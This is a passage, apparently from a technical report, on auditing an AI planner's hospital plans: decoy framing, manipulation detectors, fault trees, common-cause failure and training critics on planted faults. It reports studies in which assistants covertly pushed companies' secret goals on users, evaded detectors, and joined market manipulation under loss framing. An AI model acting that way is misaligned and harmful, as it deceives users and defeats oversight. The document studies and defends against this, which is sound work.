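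The simplest test is to reorder the plans so that each comes first equally often, and replace the labels A, B and C with neutral names. This test alone will probably find little, because placement had a small effect in the book experiment.

Restating the options takes more care, because the new words must mean the same as the old ones. "A leaves a wait of 32 minutes" and "A cuts the 60-minute wait by 28 minutes" are equivalent. "A spares patients 28 minutes of suffering" adds a claim about suffering, and if a reader responds differently to it, that claim may be the reason.

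Next, the auditor can remove dominated options. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. B is dominated on cost and wait, but it might do better on something else the managers may care about, such as staff turnover, so the auditor should ask what B offers before removing it.

The auditor can disclose risks evenly by asking the same questions about each plan: what could go wrong, how likely that is, how bad it would be and who has checked. For a plan that fills 98% of beds, the planner would then have to explain what happens in a bad winter. If the planner has no answer for one option, marking the answer as missing is more honest than leaving the question out.

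The last test compares the planner's list with an independent one. The auditor should draft some options before reading the planner's, so that the planner's choices don't limit its own. It can also go through the log of 100 candidates and keep every plan that no other candidate dominates. In the invented case, this turns up D, which changes the decision.

| Comparison | Extra cost | Extra minutes saved, as predicted | Extra minutes saved, corrected |
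|---|---|---|---|
| D instead of C | 1 million | 5 | 2.5 |
| A instead of D | 3 million | 3 | 1.5 |

Managers willing to pay 0.7 million a minute should choose D on either set of figures, because going from C to D costs at most 0.4 million a minute and going from D to A costs at least 1 million. Rewording the three listed plans would not have led them to D, because D was not on the list. But the auditor can find only options that the planner generated in the log, so the auditor's own draft has to cover the rest, including doing nothing.

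Three hospital managers are too few to measure any of these percentages. The auditor will usually have to use model readers, whose reactions may differ from people's. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues more often in simulated conversations than in real ones. A shift among model readers is therefore more useful as a reason to give the managers a neutral version than as a prediction of what they would have done. The managers could also read the plans in different orders and write down a first choice before they meet.

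### Why steering doesn't prove intent

Suppose the planner's rule was to list the two plans with the shortest predicted waits, plus the cheapest plan. That rule selects A, B and C and leaves out D, which creates a decoy and hides the best option even though nobody intended either.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a detector could tell a hidden instruction from a model's ordinary behaviour. They wrote 540 everyday decisions, such as whether an airline customer should take a 150-dollar voucher or a 420-dollar refund. They recorded which option each of 15 models preferred, then made the other option the company's secret goal. When the system prompt, which the customer never saw, contained an openly worded instruction, nine open-source models pushed that other option in 54.1% of replies. They also pushed it in 13.9% of replies when they had been given no goal, so a push alone can't establish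 that someone ordered it.

Attribution became much harder when the assistant had instructions to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser. Jiang and colleagues report detection as AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing would score 50%. Their detector, trained on openly worded instructions, scored 61% on covert pushes from open-source models and 53% on those from closed models. Two people who labelled 50 covert cases were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training the detector on several instruction styles raised its score on closed models from 53% to 84%, but most of that gain depended on including covert examples.

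Finding manipulative cues doesn't prove that they had an effect either. In one part of their study, Akbulut and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro try to change people's views on public policy. They told it either to use specific manipulative cues or to pursue a covert goal without deceiving anyone. The cues appeared in 30.3% of replies under the first instruction and 8.8% under the second. Both versions changed more minds than one-sided information cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions.

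The auditor should therefore report that adding B raised A's share among test readers from 50% to 65%. To claim more, it would need evidence from outside the plan, such as the planner's instructions. Jiang and colleagues propose that platforms require companies to register the commercial goals they give their assistants. The hospitals could likewise ask the planner's supplier whether it has any interest in the scheduling service that all three plans use.

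### What people notice

The managers are unlikely to spot the steering themselves. After the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. They scored each participant by the share of the products they named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant had noticed no bias.

| What the assistant did | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
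|---|---|---|
| Listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Promoted them actively | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

The scores are low mainly because people didn't notice any bias. Under active promotion, only 22.3% reported one, but those who did named the right products about 80% of the time. An auditor that tells the managers where to look may therefore help them more than you would expect from the scores alone.

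A general warning probably isn't enough. The warning and labels nearly doubled the detection score, but the drop in sponsored choices, from 61.2% to 55.5%, was not statistically significant. A sentence at the top of an audit saying that the plan may be slanted could easily help managers notice the slant without much changing what they choose. Giving them a neutral version of the options removes the slant without relying on them to correct for it.

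None of these studies tested formal plans, so the size of the effect on a hospital board is unknown. Managers spending 10 million have more reason to be suspicious than people choosing a cheap e-book in an 11-minute task. But the managers may have no independent sense of what a new staffing system should cost, whereas a book buyer can judge a blurb by taste.

### How researchers elicit and measure manipulation

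To test a detector, researchers need manipulative text and a way to label it. They usually produce the text by giving a model a goal that conflicts with the user's interests, and they vary how openly they state that goal. They measure how often the model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs or actions change.

Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often a model used manipulative cues and whether it succeeded in influencing people. In nine studies covering policy, finance and health, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either talked to the model or read information cards. The researchers then recorded whether participants' beliefs had changed and asked them to act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict success, and results varied by subject and country.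 In the health study, a model given only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing beliefs. An auditor's accuracy on slanted consumer advice may likewise be a poor predictor of its accuracy on hospital plans.

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the human participants with a language model to test at scale. They ran 1,000 scenarios on each of 13 models, with four turns per conversation, and had another model score each conversation for 15 manipulation strategies. Resistance dropped most steeply where conversations scored higher for fabrication, false claims of authority, or a tactic that combines a feint with bait. These were rarer than the most frequent strategies, such as excessive agreement with the user. This is a reason for an auditor to rank findings by their likely effect on the decision rather than by how often a device appears.

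Yue and colleagues also changed the goals in the system prompt for two models. DeepSeek-V3.2 used more emotional blackmail and encouraged more dependency when told to secure a particular outcome, and did less of both when told to respect the user's autonomy. With GPT-5.4, neither prompt changed the simulated user's resistance much. Versions of GPT-4o played the user and scored the conversations, so some of these patterns may reflect GPT-4o's own tendencies.

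### Automated detectors

Jiang and colleagues trained small language models to recognise when an assistant exploits a customer's distress, lack of money, lack of knowledge or isolation to promote the company's option. The detectors had to distinguish these replies from ordinary sales talk that promoted the same option. The best detector was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% of the time when it also saw the customer's message, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose models without special training averaged at most 62%. The strongest of these were GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and larger models might do better.

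The customer's message mattered most in a test where the researchers kept each reply the same but changed one sentence in the message it answered, for example from "Money is extremely tight for me right now" to "Money is not an issue for me right now". In 4,226 cases this changed whether the reply counted as exploitation. A detector that read only the reply could do no better than chance on these cases, while one that read both was right 96% of the time. A plan auditor should therefore see what the managers told the planner. If they had said they feared headlines about patients in corridors, a plan that kept mentioning such headlines might be exploiting that fear.

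The detectors generalised well to new models but less well to new kinds of manipulation. When Jiang and colleagues left one of the four vulnerabilities out of training, AUROC on it fell to 73%, compared with 84% for a detector trained on the same number of examples covering all four. So an auditor trained only on decoys and anchors might miss a slanted default. Training on 824 replies instead of several thousand also lowered AUROC, to between 60% and 66%.

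*Unknown Unknowns* examines the same problem with prompted models. Srivastav and colleagues defined ten categories of covert influence, including commercial manipulation, which covers decoy choices. They had two small models write 4,000 responses, half showing one of the ten behaviours and half showing none. Other models judged the responses, sometimes given a description of the behaviour to look for and sometimes only a general instruction to find manipulation.

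| Judging model | Missed, told the category | False positives, told the category | Missed, not told | False positives, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |

When the models weren't given the category, o3 missed half the manipulation and Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the clean responses. Neither newer models nor models that reason at length were reliably better. Srivastav and colleagues read one reasoning model's working and found that its reasoning often led it to treat manipulative responses as harmless. Putting all ten definitions into one prompt helped, but o3 still missed a third of the manipulation.

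This supports checking a plan for one named device at a time, but false alarms add up. If six separate checks each flag 10% of sound plans, and their errors are independent, 47% of sound plans will get at least one false alarm. Flags are also less reliable when the device is rare. If 5% of plans contained it, only about a third of GPT-4.1's flags would be correct, based on its error rates when told the category. An auditor can therefore use a detector to decide which framing test to run, and report a finding only when the test shows that the choice changes.

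Omissions, which leave no sentence to flag, call for a different design. Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, break the source material into single facts and check what a response does with each one. Every fact gets a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3 (decisive). A model then scores the response from 0 to 1 for omitting the fact, distorting it, steering attention away from it and making it vague. If $m_i$ is the average of the four scores, the overall index is

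$$M = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

DECOR reached an AUROC of 93.5% on 600 single responses to scenarios that put a model under pressure to deceive, with GPT-4o as the checker. Asking GPT-4o directly gave 89.9%, and the best existing method gave 93.1%, so DECOR's gain over that method was small. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the checker, DECOR reached 97.4%. It scored only 65.4% on multi-turn conversations, though that test had just 47 of them. A written plan is more like a single response than a conversation, provided that the auditor has the source documents.

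The index can hide a serious omission. For example, the hospital files state that A fills 98% of beds (weight 3), that A costs 10 million (weight 3), and that staff consultation lasted six weeks (weight 1). If the plan drops the first fact and reports the others faithfully, the first fact scores 1 for omission and 0 on the other three measures, an average of 0.25. The index is then $0.75/7$, or about 0.11, which looks harmless. In Cai and colleagues' tests, averaging the four scores worked better than taking the worst one, because models tended to spread manipulation across several forms. A plan auditor should still report the missing fact and where it appears in the files.

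An older benchmark suggests that models find it hard to recognise this kind of steering. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on 401 examples in seven categories of harm. The models averaged 84.3% on physical harm and scored lowest, at 71.4%, on harm to autonomy, the category closest to manipulative framing. They classified only harmful replies, so the benchmark does not measure how often models wrongly flag harmless ones.

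### Framing the auditor

The planner's wording can also sway the auditor, even if the planner never gets to argue back. *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026), a working manuscript, reports a simulation based on a real silver price-fixing case. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, traded silver for Deutsche Bank while another bank, UBS, asked for help moving the price. Margolin varied the wording around the requests but kept their substance the same.

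| Wording of UBS's requests | Requests the model went along with |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% |
| Emphasis on gains | 10% |
| Emphasis on losses | 25% |
| Losses, with responsibility placed on the model | 33% |

Each figure covers 60 requests in ten simulated runs. Margolin also reports that framing made the model less likely to recognise the requests as market manipulation, mainly through the accumulated conversation history. This result is more worrying for auditing because an auditor has to recognise a problem before it can report one.

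The evidence is limited because the model was a trader, not an auditor, and much larger models are now available. The loss wording was also more than a restatement, since it told the model that both banks would lose money if the price stayed up. Messages from the bank's own management, another kind of pressure, raised trading volume at least tenfold but did not increase collusion.

Models also differ widely in how they respond to pressure. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the company's goal in at most 2.1% of replies, while Gemini models followed an openly worded goal in 86% to 91%. The tests measured willingness to manipulate a customer, which may not match resistance to a slanted document, so the hospitals would have to test their chosen auditor on slanted documents.

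They could do that with the framing tests already described. One model extracts the costs, waits, risks and sources from the plan into a plain table. A copy of the auditor that has seen neither the plan nor the earlier conversation judges the table, and another copy judges the original. If the two copies rank the plans differently, either the wording has swayed the auditor or the table has left out something important, and a person can compare the table with the original to find out which.

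The auditor's own report can also steer the managers. If the auditor examines plan A closely and lists five faults but only glances at plan C, C will look safer than it is. The auditor should ask the same questions about every plan and state which checks it ran on each.

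## Finding hidden single points of failure

All three plans depend on the same scheduling service, so they all fail if it and both its backups stop working. The auditor has to find out whether anything could stop the service and both backups at once.

### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways one disaster could happen. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Bell Laboratories, which introduced it in 1962, and to Boeing, which then developed it for aerospace. The analyst starts with the disaster, known as the top event, and works down through its causes to basic events, such as a failed component. Gates connect each event to the causes below it. An event above an OR gate happens if any of its causes happens, and an event above an AND gate happens only if they all do.

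In the hospital plan, the top event is that no scheduling service works. It sits above an AND gate because it happens only if the main service and both backups fail.

Suppose, though, that all three run on computers rented from one cloud provider. Each service then stops if it has a fault of its own or if the provider goes down, which puts an OR gate under each service. Let $M$, $B_1$ and $B_2$ be faults in the main service and the two backups, and let $P$ be a provider outage. With addition standing for OR and multiplication for AND, the top event is

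$$T = (M + P)(B_1 + P)(B_2 + P) = P + M B_1 B_2$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives eight combinations. Seven of them include $P$, which is enough by itself, so those seven reduce to $P$.

A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. This tree has two minimal cut sets, $\{P\}$ and $\{M, B_1, B_2\}$. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set with one member. Here that is $\{P\}$, the provider. It stays hidden if the plan names the three services without mentioning who hosts them.

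Finding cut sets doesn't require probabilities, so it suits a plan that nobody has tried before. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, note that the usual risk calculation multiplies each event's frequency by its consequence and adds up the results. This is hard when nobody can list the possible events or estimate how often they happen. In such cases they recommend qualitative methods, including fault trees.

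### Common-cause failure

Failure rates, where available, show how much a shared cause matters. Suppose each of three scheduling services is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, all three are down together $0.01^3$ of the time, or about 32 seconds a year.

Now suppose a tenth of each service's downtime comes from the shared provider. The provider is then down 0.1% of the time, and it takes all three services with it for nearly 9 hours a year. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If $q$ is the fraction of time each service is down and $\beta$ is the share of that downtime with a common cause, then

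$$P(\text{all down}) \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^3$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first term gives 8.76 hours a year and the second gives 23 seconds. Each service is still down 1% of the time, so the auditor can't detect the problem from the suppliers' individual uptime figures.

| Arrangement | Time with no scheduling, per year |
|---|---|
| Three independent services | 32 seconds |
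| Three services on one provider | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| Four services on one provider | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| Three services, one of them moved to a separate provider | Just under 6 minutes |

Adding a fourth service on the same provider would save the hospitals about 23 seconds a year, while moving one existing backup to another provider would save more than eight and a half hours, if that provider really is separate.

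The 32-second figure also depends heavily on the assumption that the services fail independently. If they share one ten-thousandth of their downtime, the total doubles to about a minute. A few years of outage logs could not rule out an overlap that small, so an auditor should distrust any plan that multiplies small failure rates and presents the result as a forecast.

### Assumptions, data, credentials and people

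A common cause need not be a machine. All the examples below are invented.

| What the plan shares | Apparent protection | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption | The hospitals can switch to plan C if A disappoints. | Both plans rely on one forecast of winter arrivals, and it is too low. |
| A data source | Three services can each schedule patients. | All three read bed numbers from one feed, and it freezes. |
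| A credential | Two backups stand ready. | All three services accept the same administrator password, and an attacker steals it. |
| A person | Staff can switch to a backup by hand. | Only one engineer knows how, and she is on leave. |
| The planner | The planner will watch for harm and reverse the plan. | The planner judges harm with the simulator that misled it in the first place. |

Offering three options doesn't protect a plan against a bad forecast if all three depend on that forecast. The same problem arises when the planner is the plan's only safeguard. Harm then requires both a bad plan and a failure to notice it, which belong under an AND gate in a fault tree, but one mistaken belief can cause both. An auditor built on the same model as the planner might share that belief.

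The auditor usually can't estimate $\beta$ in these cases because assumptions don't have outage logs. It can still report the forecast as a single point of failure and suggest making a second forecast from different data.

Every plan has some single points of failure. All three of these plans need the board's approval, for example, and reporting that would waste the managers' time. A finding is worth reporting if the plan claims a protection that may not exist, or if a failure would do serious harm before anyone could respond.

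### Starting from the components

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) usually works from the bottom up, the opposite direction from a fault tree. The analyst lists the components and the ways each could fail, then traces the effects upwards. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, date the method to a US military procedure of 1949. The international standard IEC 60812 describes this version, though a car-industry standard now starts from the whole system and works down.

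In an FMEA of the hospital plan, the failure of any one scheduling service would look harmless because another service takes over. The provider gets an entry only if somebody thinks to list it as a component. If somebody does, the single point of failure is immediately clear, because the entry must cover what happens when the provider fails.

FMEA can also find problems that don't lead to the top event a fault-tree analyst chose. For example, a scheduling service might keep running but use yesterday's bed numbers. A fault tree about services going down would not include that failure, but an FMEA would, because it lists the ways a service can go wrong. An auditor has reason to use both methods.

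Younus and colleagues also describe FMEA's weaknesses. Analysts often identify failures by brainstorming, which makes the results subjective, and the exercise becomes speculative when a system has no failure history. The method also tends to miss unexpected interactions between components.

Interactions between components can cause an accident even when none of them has failed. Suppose the scheduling service sends ambulances to the hospital with the shortest wait, but updates the waits only every half hour. It could send half an hour's ambulances to one hospital while every component works as designed. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues explain in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) that Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) exists for such cases. An STPA analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system, then asks how each control action could be unsafe.

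### A valid plan can still be fragile

Early research on models as plan checkers covered only whether a plan's steps could be carried out and would reach the goal. In 2023, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati had a language model criticise its own plans in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. According to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, the improvement was modest because the model accepted too many invalid plans.

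That result is now out of date. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* raised a 2024 model's success on similar puzzles from 49.8% to 89.3%, using step-by-step checking and a vote among five critiques. A perfect checker would have raised it to 91.5%. The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. On a somewhat harder set of puzzles, the model solved about 56% with no critique, 57.5% when told only to verify the plan, and 79.5% with detailed checking instructions. Accepting invalid plans was still the most common error.

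For formal puzzles, researchers now generally use a program to decide whether a plan is valid. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes the standard program, VAL, which checks that each action's preconditions hold and that the final state meets the goal. If a precondition fails, VAL reports the first action affected. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) used VAL to verify model-written plans, some several hundred steps long. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) likewise checked 1,800 attempts by models and agents, and found that success varied more between models than between prompting methods or agent designs. Both studies measured how well models write plans, which is a different skill from auditing them.

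Even if VAL could check the hospital plan, a pass would mean only that the plan works when every action has its expected effect. A plan that depends entirely on one cloud provider would pass.

The best evidence that these are separate skills comes from *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on eight kinds of question about formal planning problems. For one kind, the models had to find landmarks, facts that must become true at some point in every valid plan. A landmark resembles the hospitals' cloud provider, since every route to the goal depends on it. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weights model, scored 93.1% at validating plans but only 53.8% at finding landmarks.

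In the models Huang and colleagues tested, greater size and longer reasoning improved the skills involved in validation but did little to help the models find landmarks. None of the models had more than 27 billion parameters or was a leading proprietary model, so the gap may be smaller in the strongest systems. Still, a high score at checking plans is poor evidence that a model can find what a plan depends on.

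### How the auditor conducts the search

| Step | Who or what does it | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Extract stated dependencies | A language model reads the plan and contracts. | Three scheduling services and one bed-data feed |
| Search for unstated ones | A language model works through a checklist, and staff and suppliers fill the gaps. | Who hosts each service? |
| Build the fault tree | A language model drafts it and a person checks it. | A provider outage under all three services |
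| Compute the cut sets | Ordinary software | $\{P\}$ and $\{M, B_1, B_2\}$ |
| Ask for evidence of independence | A language model drafts the questions, suppliers answer them and engineers run tests. | Outage logs and a trial shutdown |

When extracting the dependencies that a plan states, an auditor can find more of them by accepting more false alarms. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) had four models, all now superseded, list the control components described in 100 patents, as the first step of a System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

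| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| Four differently worded queries, with the answers pooled | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| Pooled answers, then four checks of each one against the patent | 81.4% | 73.8% |

Repeated queries have a common-cause problem too, because they tend to miss the same components. Four queries together missed 7.9% of components, but would have missed only about 1.4% if each had missed components independently at the single-query rate. Presumably some components are hard to spot however the question is worded.

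Chen and Fleming attribute much of the remaining loss of precision to components that appeared under several names. If one contract names the hosting provider and another mentions only "our hosting partner", a plan auditor may enter two separate events in the tree. The software will then treat them as independent, and the single point of failure will not appear in the results. Chen and Fleming found that models usually answer no when asked out of context whether two names mean the same thing, and that they do better when given the document. If the names come from separate contracts, the auditor may need a third document that connects them.

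The auditor should also read whole documents where it can. *From Documents to Database* (Kabakci-Zorlu, Lorenzi et al., 2025) tested how well a small IBM model could list the places where 12 types of equipment could fail. With a full guide to the equipment, the model found 84% of the places on an expert list, and 99% of its answers were correct. With only the five most relevant passages, it found 72%, and 66% of its answers were correct. The researchers had written the expert answers into the guides, so the model would probably score lower with real manuals.

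**Searching for unstated dependencies** is the most important step in finding hidden faults and the one with the least evidence. None of these evaluations measured how often a model finds a dependency that the documents don't mention. Chen and Fleming limited their method to answers contained in a single document, and Wang and colleagues gave their models finished fault trees.

The closest evidence is a baseline test by Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues in which the model had no guide. The model found 11% of the failure locations, and 95% of its answers matched nothing on the expert list. A larger model would probably have learned more about common equipment, but no model could learn from training who hosts a particular hospital's backup.

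Tetteh and colleagues tested a related ability by having an STPA tool analyse its own design. They had already derived 29 safety principles for such tools, such as logging every call to a model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 26, and a weaker pair of models recovered 15. These scores measure agreement with the researchers' existing list, not the rate of missed hazards.

A checklist should help, because models recognise dependencies more easily than they think of them. In Huang and colleagues' tests with step-by-step reasoning, models averaged 78% on yes-or-no questions about landmarks and 29% when they had to produce the landmarks. But guessing would score about 50% on the yes-or-no questions.

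Ordinary software can generate the checklist, which covers who hosts each component, who supplies its data, who can switch it off and who knows how to repair it. Tetteh and colleagues' tool has a similar design, in which the model must fill each blank or justify leaving it empty. Chen and Fleming found that systematic enumeration raised the average number of hazard scenarios per patent from 4 to 111. They didn't check how many of the scenarios described real hazards, so an auditor would still have to sort through them. If the hospital documents don't contain an answer, the auditor should ask the supplier instead of guessing.

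A small omission from a fault tree can spoil the analysis that follows. In an early example from *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024), Microsoft Copilot drew a fault tree for a system that needs two of its three components to work. The system fails if any two components fail, but Copilot included only A with B and A with C, and left out B with C.

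Current models are much stronger, but they can still make mistakes when translating a problem into formal terms. Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B to write a program that lists every reachable state of a planning problem and works out the answer from that list. Its landmark score fell from 53.8% to 22.3%, mostly because the program described the wrong problem. Whenever the program listed the states correctly, its answer was also correct. A person should therefore check the hospital tree against the contracts before anyone runs software on it.

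Computing the cut sets needs no language model. A program can find single points of failure by switching on each basic event by itself and checking whether the top event follows. A tree with 140 basic events takes 140 checks, and testing every pair takes another 9,730.

Language models are less dependable at working through a fault tree. Wang and colleagues built 126 fault trees, averaging 140 nodes each. Models drafted most of them and experts reviewed them. Given a tree, a model had to locate every fault by questioning a simulated user who gave vague answers and corrected earlier ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 53.8% of cases. Its success rate was 70% with one or two faults and 41% with five or more. About 13% of its errors came from misreading the tree, while almost half were planning errors, such as asking again about something the user had already answered. This task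 is harder than computing cut sets, but the results are a good reason to leave exact calculations to software.

**Asking for evidence of independence.** The auditor can ask each supplier for its hosting contract, its subcontractors and a log of when its outages started and ended, then check how long the outages overlap. If two services are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, their outages should overlap for about 53 minutes a year. With the shared provider described above, they would overlap for about nine and a half hours. But a shared provider may have one long outage every few years, so a year with little overlap doesn't prove that the services are independent.

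A trial shutdown gives more direct evidence. Engineers can switch off the main service at a quiet time and see whether a backup takes over. This tests the switch-over but won't reveal whether both services depend on the same provider, because the provider keeps running. To test for that, engineers would have to cut both services off from the provider, ideally in a copy of the system that isn't used to treat patients.

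The auditor should be cautious about proposing repairs. Gutfraind and Bier asked a reasoning model to suggest safeguards for each component of software projects. They reported that its raw output was "usually infeasible or too complex", though it included some interesting ideas.

If the suppliers won't disclose who hosts the services, the auditor hasn't shown that the backups share a provider. It should report that nobody has confirmed the backups are independent, and that the hospitals could be without scheduling for nearly 9 hours a year if a tenth of the downtime is shared. The managers could then make disclosure a condition of the contract.

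## Building training examples with known faults

An auditor learning to find these faults needs to practise on plans whose faults are already known, because otherwise nobody can tell which of its findings to reward. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) met a version of this problem in mathematics. They rewarded a critic based on whether a second model answered correctly after reading the critique. Depending on the exact reward, the critic became either too timid about wrong answers or so aggressive that the second model abandoned right ones. Training went better when the researchers first rewarded the critic for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. They could do this because the mathematics problems came with answers, which hospital plans don't.

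### Four sources of known faults

| Source | Main cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Someone has to edit each plan and check that the edit does harm. | The faults are ones that the planter could think of. |
| Expert review | Each plan takes hours of skilled reading. | Any fault the experts miss counts as sound. |
| Past plans with known outcomes | Outcomes take years, and there are few records. | The records cover only plans that somebody carried out and faults that somebody noticed. |
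| Simulated environments | Someone has to build the simulator and test it. | The simulator's mistakes become the "truth" that the auditor learns. |

Experts can list the faults in training examples, but their lists are incomplete. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts reviewed the same 50 code changes several times, and each pass found real issues that the previous one had missed, with no sign of the list nearing completion. If an auditor reports a real fault that isn't on the list, training will penalise it for a correct finding.

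Zhang and colleagues instead count a comment as useful if the programmer then changes the code to address it. This gave them more than 500,000 scored code changes with little effort, but it measures whether programmers act on a comment, not whether the comment is correct. In more than half of the reviewed changes, no human did anything after the review, so the programmer may never have read it. The same approach with hospital managers would reward a false finding that persuaded them to change a good plan.

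Labels based on past outcomes also miss real faults. For *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took copies of 20 software projects from January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. AI agents searching the old copies found at most 20.8% of these bugs, and no more than 8.1% of any agent's findings matched one. Yet a separate check of a sample of the findings judged about 85% valid, which suggests that most were real bugs the maintainers hadn't fixed. The labels were also uncertain. In a sample of 100 supposed bugs, a person rejected 12 and a model rejected 17, but only six were rejected by both.

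Hospital outcomes would be even harder to use. A good plan can fail because of a bad flu season, and nobody learns what the rejected plans would have done.

A simulated environment avoids this because the developer can run every plan, including the bad ones. It should be more detailed than the planner's simulator, so that plans that exploit the planner's simulator do visibly worse in it. Over-optimised answers did worse in the same way on Gao and colleagues' "gold" model. But the auditor will learn to accept any mistaken assumption that the two simulators share.

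Planting faults is the most practical way to produce most of the training data, because the correct finding for each fault is already known. Expert-reviewed and historical plans are scarcer and more useful for testing whether the training carried over to real faults.

### CriticGPT

The best-documented attempt to train a critic on planted faults is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model in 2024. The models are long out of date, so its results are only of historical interest, but the method is still a good template.

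In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to put subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT. The programmers then described each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing the code. In one example, a function that should create several separate lists creates several references to the same list, so changing one changes them all. The programmers also ran an existing critic on each bug and were asked to check that it missed the bug at least once in three tries. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

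The same programmer then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on their own description. Raters agreed more often on whether a critique had caught a specified bug than on whether it was thorough or petty. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on it.

A critic that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this with a search procedure that runs when the critic is used. It forces the critic to quote a passage and comment on it, samples four versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and continues from those. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the procedure picks the one with the highest value of

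$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted passages and $\lambda$ is a setting that the user chooses. A higher $\lambda$ gives a more thorough critique with more invented problems. The user can therefore change the balance without retraining the critic, though the researchers didn't know which balance would help people most.

They tested the critic on planted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier rater had caught.

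| Critiques compared | Bugs | Raters preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | Planted | Over 80% |
| CriticGPT against a person | Natural | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | Natural | 62.7% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | Natural | 60.4% |

These percentages measure preferences, not detection rates. McAleese and colleagues also measured detection and found that both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the programmers, even though the programmers typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented problems than those CriticGPT wrote by itself. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own.

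The planted bugs seem to have been essential. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both kinds of bug in automated grading. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters disagreed too much when they had no known bug to look for, which made the reward model worse.

CriticGPT's training also transferred somewhat beyond code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. Where it claimed to find a problem, people agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's quality. When a second rater looked at "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. Part of this difference arises because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out. Still, the result gives some hope that an auditor trained on one kind of plan would be useful on another.

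### Later code reviewers

CriticGPT reviewed only short pieces of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can read a whole codebase and run the code. With this access, a model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it was shown only the proposed change. Training it specifically for review improved it further. Training examples for a plan auditor should likewise pair the plan with the contracts, data and search log, because many faults are visible only in those records.

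At OpenAI, programmers changed code in response to 53% of the AI reviewer's comments on changes written by people, compared with 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding model. The reviewer also found fewer of the known issues in model-written code, and its performance there dropped faster when it had less time to think. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed that code, so it may have missed the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, or the model-written bugs may have been harder to find. Either way, an auditor's score on plans written by people may overstate how well it will do on plans written by an AI.

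### Planting faults in the hospital plan

Each faulty plan needs a sound partner that differs only in the fault. Otherwise the auditor may learn to associate faults with irrelevant features, such as a plan's length or the hospital it came from. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev used such pairs for code in 2022. Because programs that differ by one word can be hard for a model to distinguish, they added a training term that pushed the model's internal representations of the two versions apart.

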